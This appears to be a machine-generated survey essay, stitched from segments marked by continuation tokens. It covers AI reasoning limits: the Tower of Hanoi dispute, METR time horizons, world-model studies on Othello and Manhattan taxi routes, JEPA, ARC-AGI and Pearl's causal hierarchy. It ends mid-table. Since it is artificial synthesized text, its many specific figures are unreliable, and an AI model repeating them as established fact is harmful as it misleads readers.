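In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

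According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models handled the opening moves of the Tower of Hanoi but did much worse beyond about eight disks, breaking rules and repeating positions. They also wrote less reasoning on puzzles past their limit, although those puzzles required more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning broke down, since the method for solving the puzzle is well known and is the same for any number of disks.

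Critics answered that the test partly measured how much a model can write. At ten tokens per move, a solution for fifteen disks takes about 330,000 tokens, five times the reasoning limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached in the planning tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary trial in which several models wrote a short program to print all the moves for fifteen disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The paper also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while a much shorter puzzle may offer many choices at every step.

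Another objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Some of the larger versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, had no solution, so a failing score on them doesn't measure a model's planning.

These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not on the smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at nine disks, where the 511-move solution would fit in roughly 5,000 tokens. It also collapsed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Randomness in the model's output does not explain the Tower of Hanoi result either. Models usually choose each token partly at random, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong, but when the researchers removed the randomness, R1 collapsed one disk earlier.

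A model that can write the program but not carry out 511 moves has the right method but executes it unreliably, as most people would. An agent can run the program instead, so the Apple results are a fair criticism of a model working alone but a weak criticism of broad scaling, which includes tools. Models also soon improved at unaided execution. GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

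### Do errors compound?

LeCun has argued that long answers are a problem in principle for models that write one token after another. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. At that rate, GPT-5's long plan would have had about a one in 35 million chance of being free of mistakes.

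The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes are permanent. If a model notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, so it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Mistakes are easiest to repair when they are visible and reversible, as when a program fails a test. An agent that has sent the wrong email can't undo it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

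The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains evidence against this. METR ran a GPT-5 agent six times on each task. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from random slips that built up.

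### How METR measures long tasks

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to AI agents and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

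*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for two later Anthropic models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from a new and harder set of tasks.

| Model | Released or reported | 50% time horizon |
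|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The horizon doubled about every four months from the first row of the table to the last. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. It has grown more than thirtyfold, but it should have stalled if LeCun's formula described a fixed limit.

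The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the older test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

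Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require very many short tasks to measure.

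### From tests to real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

METR's November update added a few tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own use, and staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Faisal adds that most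 of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own researchers' use of agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of a few hours in that setting, perhaps a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

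In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that in Google's. His comparison is indirect, because he converts scores on a general capability index into METR horizons. The gap may also partly reflect the assignments themselves, since some are impossible as stated or lack information the agent needs, and employees may hand over their hardest problems. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall with a different method. None of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

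### Memory and continual learning

The agents' lack of experience with a project may explain part of this gap. METR compares them with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who has been there for two years knows which tests are unreliable and which colleague to ask, and may finish the same task in a fraction of the time. A language model does not gain experience in this way because its parameters are fixed after training.

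What an agent learns during a job has to fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. If an agent with a million-token window produces a million tokens each working day, then after a year of 250 working days the window holds 0.4% of its history. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort averaged 13 million tokens each in under four days. Longer windows help, but in the standard design the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

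Developers get around the limit by having agents condense their history, keep notes and search old records. This can help a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But when Huang and colleagues had smaller models keep files of visited states and dead ends, seven of eight did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning. Notes also work better for facts, such as where a firm keeps its invoices, than for skills, such as negotiating.

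Continual learning would change the parameters themselves. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities because both depend on the same parameters. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the damage, as does freezing the original network and training a small addition to it. Both methods suit occasional updates with carefully chosen data. Learning from each day's work is harder, because most of it comes without a reliable score, and a model trained on its own mistakes may repeat them. A company would also have to keep one customer's confidential information out of the model's answers to another, and test every altered copy for safety.

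Lasting improvements still come mostly from new versions of a model. Frequent releases can add knowledge that thousands of workplaces share, but not the habits of one office. METR's time horizons don't measure whether notes compensate for this, because each task starts afresh. A better test would give agents and new employees the same job for several months and compare how quickly their error rates fall.

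## World models

To plan, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions. Many researchers think this requires a world model, an internal representation of how an environment is arranged and how it changes. They disagree about whether language models have one, partly because the term is loosely defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

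Three claims about world models are easy to confuse. The first is that a model's internal activity encodes facts about an environment, which researchers can read out. The second is that the model uses those facts when it answers. The third and most demanding is that the facts stay accurate, and the model keeps using them correctly, when conditions differ from those in training. A taxi driver could memorise the street plan but still follow habitual routes, and get lost when a road closed.

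### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which keep changing.

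Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input included no rules or picture of the board and did not show which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

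On new games, the version trained on random games made illegal top predictions only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The championship version did so 5% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and retrained the model. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

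They then tested whether the model represented the board by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the activity of one layer of Othello-GPT whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% on an untrained copy of the model, so Othello-GPT had learned most of this information from the move lists.

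A successful probe shows that the model encodes the board, but the model might not use that encoding to make predictions. So Li and colleagues edited the encoding and measured how the predictions changed. To turn a white disc black, for example, they adjusted the model's activity until the probe classified the square as black, then repeated this in each later layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, which cannot have appeared in the model's training data.

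The successful probe was itself a neural network, so it might have been working out part of the board rather than reading it. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can do much less of this, but Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and each moves by trapping the other's discs. When they labelled discs "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for "black" and "white". They could then flip a disc by adding a single vector to each layer's activity, with an average of 0.10 errors.

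Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's internal representation of the board is only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of a game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board was correct. Few squares are empty by then, so simple cues may be enough to pick out the legal moves. But editing the representation late in a game still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the model uses both the cues and the board.

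Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. So there is good evidence that models trained on Othello both encode the board and use it.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

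A high rate of legal moves can be misleading evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, keeping no record of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are hardly ever full.

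A stricter proposed test compares the continuations a model accepts after two different routes to the same street corner. If the drivers on both routes are heading for the same destination, any continuation possible for one is possible for the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes.

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. All the models did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

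On the stricter test, where a perfect map would score 1, that model scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, and it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan.

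They then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, as a road closure might, and measured how many trips remained valid:

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In the study, the model trained on shortest routes gave good directions but failed at the first detour. People often cite this result, but the model trained on random walks handled detours well until they made up most of the trip. It did worse when the researchers chose the turns to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 75% of turns this way, about half its trips remained valid.

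The difference probably comes from the training data. A model trained only on shortest routes has no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Othello-GPT with forced moves. The version trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while the version trained on expert games failed immediately.

### An accurate map and a lost driver

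Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found a much better map than its routes implied. From this activity, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also identify which intersection a given turn led to, with 89% accuracy on intersections they had held back.

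The model also used this map. In one experiment, the researchers changed the model's encoded position to a different intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of intersections, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. They also found an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

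The model made illegal turns because it packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, which makes their representations overlap. If the signal for the true position becomes weak, the signal for another intersection can overpower it, and the model may choose a turn that exists at that intersection but not at the true one. Most of these confusions are harmless, because intersections with overlapping representations usually allow the same turns. But the signal was especially weak on long trips when the destination was still far away. Such situations were rare in training, where rides typically started 9 moves from the goal, and more common in the tests, where the median distance was 32 moves.

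When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On trips where they forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, success rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains many of the failures, though more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

These results correct the original study's conclusion about the random-walk model but not its conclusion about the model trained on shortest routes, in which the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The random-walk model also shows that two of the three claims can be true while the third is false, since it encoded an accurate map and used it, yet became unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. For a passenger, losing track of the car's position matters about as much as having a bad map.

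*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi study with smaller models. They had 88 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as the original random-walk model, but the same number of layers. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a model of this design avoided illegal turns on 97% of ordinary trips and completed 78% of the detour trips. Extra layers helped far more than extra width, and the kind of training data mattered most. This counts against expecting scale alone to produce a reliable map, although a model trained from scratch on one city is very different from a commercial language model.

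### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides. The force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would make a similar step from prediction to explanation. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

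The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, giving it some true values as examples. A few examples should have been enough if it had already represented something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method that received the true positions, speeds and masses led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

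Three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly on a small version of the task. They received a planet's positions and the force at ten of 450 moments, and had to fill in the rest. But they were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise that it was a physics problem as well as solve it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Nothing in the input showed that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501, and the model learned the arrangement only approximately. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law that depends on them.

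Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise in training to make the model more robust. They also varied how many past positions the model could see, which turned out to decide what it learned. For short time steps Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜ × Δt²

where aₜ is its acceleration, which equals the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions can't get the bend right without working out the acceleration, and in such a model the researchers could read the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). A model that saw 100 positions could fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The ellipse's dimensions were almost perfectly readable from that model, and the force less so (about 0.9).

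The model that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because noise in any one position affected it less. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that predicting well enough requires understanding the process behind the data, since the training objective favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's laws on these data. His supporters can reply that a few isolated planets are an unusually narrow case, and that ellipses would fail on data where planets noticeably disturb one another.

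Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary network can represent force without having the formula built in. But they knew that two positions were the right number because they already knew Newton's laws. Their orbits all had the same central mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. They speculate that a Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

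The orbit study also tested Othello models, with more mixed results. Vafa and colleagues trained several models further to predict the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true one, as if the models had kept only the information needed to predict the next move. But earlier training on moves still helped with new questions. With that training, one network was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75% without it. The random-walk taxi model also grouped intersections by their legal turns while keeping an accurate map, so this kind of grouping doesn't prove that the rest of the world model is missing.

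### What a general agent must have learned

In these experiments, researchers had to look for a world model in one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent, whatever its design or training, must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals.

The theorem describes an environment by its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent can see the full state. The agent receives a goal of up to n subgoals in sequence, and its success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time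 and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices and watches what it does. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet either by taking action A first and then having the door open at most 50 times in 100 presses, or by taking action B first and then having it open more than 50 times. A competent agent chooses B. The observer raises the threshold step by step, and the agent switches to A when the threshold passes about 70. The observer can infer the probability from the point at which the agent switches, and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

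The error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and 0.07 if it can handle 101. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have learned its environment more precisely. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at its task even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

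An experiment with 20 states and five actions recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to partly hidden environments. It also showed that the result holds for agents that master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

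The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can also satisfy the theorem's conditions with badly wrong estimates for rare events, which are where the taxi model went wrong. Nobody has shown that a language model meets the conditions outside small artificial environments.

At least where the theorem's assumptions apply, critics cannot accept that an agent reliably achieves long and varied goals in an environment and also deny that it has a predictive model of that environment. To deny the model, they have to show that the agent's success is narrower than it looks. The theorem also makes scaling harder to defend, because no amount of training will produce a general agent unless the agent learns how the world works, and parts of the world are very hard to predict.

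### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun agrees that intelligent agents need world models, but he doubts that predicting words will produce good ones. Besides arguing that errors compound, he objects to making a system predict every detail. For example, a system that predicts the next frame of a video from a car, pixel by pixel, has to predict how each leaf on the roadside trees will move, which is impossible and irrelevant to driving.

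His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a hidden part. A third network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first. Training reduces the difference between the estimated and actual lists without comparing pixels, so the system can ignore the leaves and still represent the car ahead. The designers also have to prevent collapse, in which the networks turn every video into the same list, making the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

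V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, is a large test of this idea. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the model trained on over a million hours of internet video. It identified the movement in short clips with 77% accuracy. On a harder test, which involved predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, its five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time.

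The robot results are more relevant to planning. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model trained on about 1 million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot-arm video to learn how actions change the camera image. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of different actions as lists of numbers and looks for those that bring it closer to the list for its goal. It could pick up and move objects in places that were not in its training data, with no training on those tasks. Most of what it learned about the physical world came from the other video, which helps with the shortage of robot data. But people supplied the subgoals, which is the hard part of planning a long task.

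LeCun's approach and language models may be complementary. The V-JEPA 2 team connected its video network to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. In their rerun of the taxi study, Beckmann and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models, training some to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. They could then read the street connections from these models with 95% accuracy, up from 82%, but the models' success on detours rose by only one percentage point.

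LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models, so he now has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the approach.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Othello-GPT and the taxi models were each trained on millions of examples from one world. People can learn how a new game works in a few minutes, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded ARC Prize, thinks this ability matters more than skill gained from so much training. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls generalisation to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence" and contrasts it with skill at tasks that a system can prepare for in advance. By this standard, a model trained on a million games of Othello shows little intelligence by playing another.

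The first two versions of ARC-AGI are puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. By December 2024, after five years, no entrant had reached the 85% target on the first version. The second was harder for machines. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second in May 2025, and the test's designers regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

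ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of world models because its games come without instructions. A player has to try an action, see what changes and use the result to predict what other actions will do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities the games require.

When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. The November scores in the table are from two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

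| Model | Date | Standard setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 96.7% to 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so comparing it with Fable's 79% would mix a difference between models with a difference between setups. On the standard setup, which both used, Fable was almost nine points ahead.

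The setup matters because a world model is useful only if it lasts. Suppose a model discovers early in a game that stepping on a red tile opens a gate, and needs this fact 200 actions later. In the standard setup, only the model's notes carry over, so it loses the discovery if its note is poor. The standard score therefore measures note-taking as well as learning. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to preserve a model's hidden reasoning, as the alternative setup in September did. But a setup that suits one company's models makes it harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model.

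The jump from under 1% to 70% or more on the standard setup is strong evidence that language models can learn how an unfamiliar environment works and use what they learn. It is some of the best evidence for broad scaling, though not for narrow scaling.

Chollet's distinction between novelty and preparation still leaves room for doubt, because each game is new to the model but the type of game is not, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize's decision not to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI fits Chollet's own standard, that AGI arrives when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A perfect score on one test cannot meet that standard, because someone may devise another. But the first ARC-AGI was unbeaten after five years, while the third lasted eight months before a model scored 100% on any setup. Such tasks seem to be getting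 harder to invent, at least those that run on a computer and have a clear way to win.

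## Causal reasoning

To plan, an agent needs to know what its actions would change, and it often can't learn this by observation alone. People carry umbrellas when the streets are wet, but opening an umbrella doesn't make the street wet. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who gave the distinction between correlation and causation a mathematical form, argues that a system trained only on observations cannot make it. If he is right, and if text counts as observation, no amount of text would teach a language model about cause and effect.

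### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions into three levels. Association is about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease. Intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, such as whether taking an aspirin will make a headache go away. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where x happens to occur, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone makes x occur.

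The answers can point in opposite directions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug for a dangerous disease. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to the disease, and nearly all of them have a symptom that nobody else has. Doctors usually give the drug to people with that symptom. The drug saves every resistant person who takes it and kills everyone else who takes it.

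| Level | Group | Share who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Association | People who happened to take the drug | 74% |
| Association | People who happened not to take it | 32% |
| Intervention | Everyone, if all had to take it | 25% |
| Intervention | Everyone, if nobody could take it | 40% |
| Counterfactual | Untreated people who died, had they taken it | 2% |
| Counterfactual | Untreated people who survived, had they taken it | 11% |

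Giving the drug to everyone would cause more deaths. Someone who saw only the medical records would think it more than doubled the chance of survival, because the doctors chose their patients well.

### Two coins and a theorem

A simpler example shows why more records would not help. In model one, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model two, a hidden fair coin Z sets both X and Y. In both models, an observer sees X and Y both equal 1 half the time and both equal 0 the other half, so no number of observations can separate the models. If somebody forces X to be 1, however, Y is always 1 in model one, while in model two it still follows the hidden coin and is 1 with probability 0.5. Ten trials with X forced to 1 would almost certainly show which model is correct.

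Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. The trial results are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any system of causes, data from one level cannot answer every question about higher levels. The exceptions have zero probability of being chosen when a system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because some other system always produces the same observations but responds differently to interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues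 add that neither more computing power nor more data can resolve the ambiguity.

They warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, even though it seems to refute scaling. It concerns what follows from data alone. Researchers who can add assumptions, for example about which variables could affect which, can often draw causal conclusions from observations.

### What the theorem means for a text predictor

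Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations. Whether a language model is such a system depends on what it observes. The theorem applies to the variables in the learner's data, which for a language model are tokens. So a model can't generally learn from existing text how an author's later words would change if someone forced the author to use a different word earlier. But the effect of a drug on patients is something the text describes, not a relation between tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

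A text predictor observes a sentence such as "we assigned patients at random, and fewer of the treated ones survived" as ordinary text, but the sentence reports the result of an intervention. The model must assume that the report is true, and the theorem allows assumptions of this kind. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from reports. An agent can also get around the theorem by acting and observing the results, which gives it interventional data of its own.

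### Recalling causal facts

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text provides a "loop hole" in the theorem but think models gain little from it. In their example, a scientist could use measurements from many towns and mountain ranges to work out that temperature falls as altitude rises. A language model can pick this up from Wikipedia, along with any false claims in its other sources. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the answer was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error.

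Zečević and colleagues did not prove this, and they regard two of the three things a proof would need as infeasible to check in practice. Their tests of language models give it mixed support. In one, a prompt stated that A causes B, B causes C and so on, and the model had to judge whether an early letter caused a later one. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all 20, although they suspected that GPT-4 had trained on the questions. GPT-4 also answered all six questions correctly in a version that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". A model cannot learn from an encyclopedia whether a Quab causes a Blaong. It may well have learned from text that causes form chains, but applying a general rule to new cases is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

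The charge of parroting is more convincing for another kind of test. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. Statistical methods for this task use only the measurements, while a language model can use what it has read about the names. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite this work as evidence that language models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on causal benchmarks, but note that researchers dispute how they do it. Recall probably explains most of the accuracy on well-known pairs. It can give a scientist a sensible first guess about causes, but it doesn't help with a cause that nobody has written about.

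### Calculating from a stated causal graph

A test of reasoning therefore has to make remembered facts useless. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, does this by stating which variables affect which, giving the relevant probabilities and asking for a yes or no answer. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), CLadder's 10,112 questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Some are about everyday matters, such as whether making students drink coffee would raise their exam scores. Others contradict common sense, such as by saying that ear shape affects tar in the lungs, or use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet".

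In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and gave them to old and new models. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as question length, certain phrases and which of two probabilities was larger.

| System | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider bias |
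|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 94% | 93% | 70% |
| Random forest | 87% | 49% | 100% |

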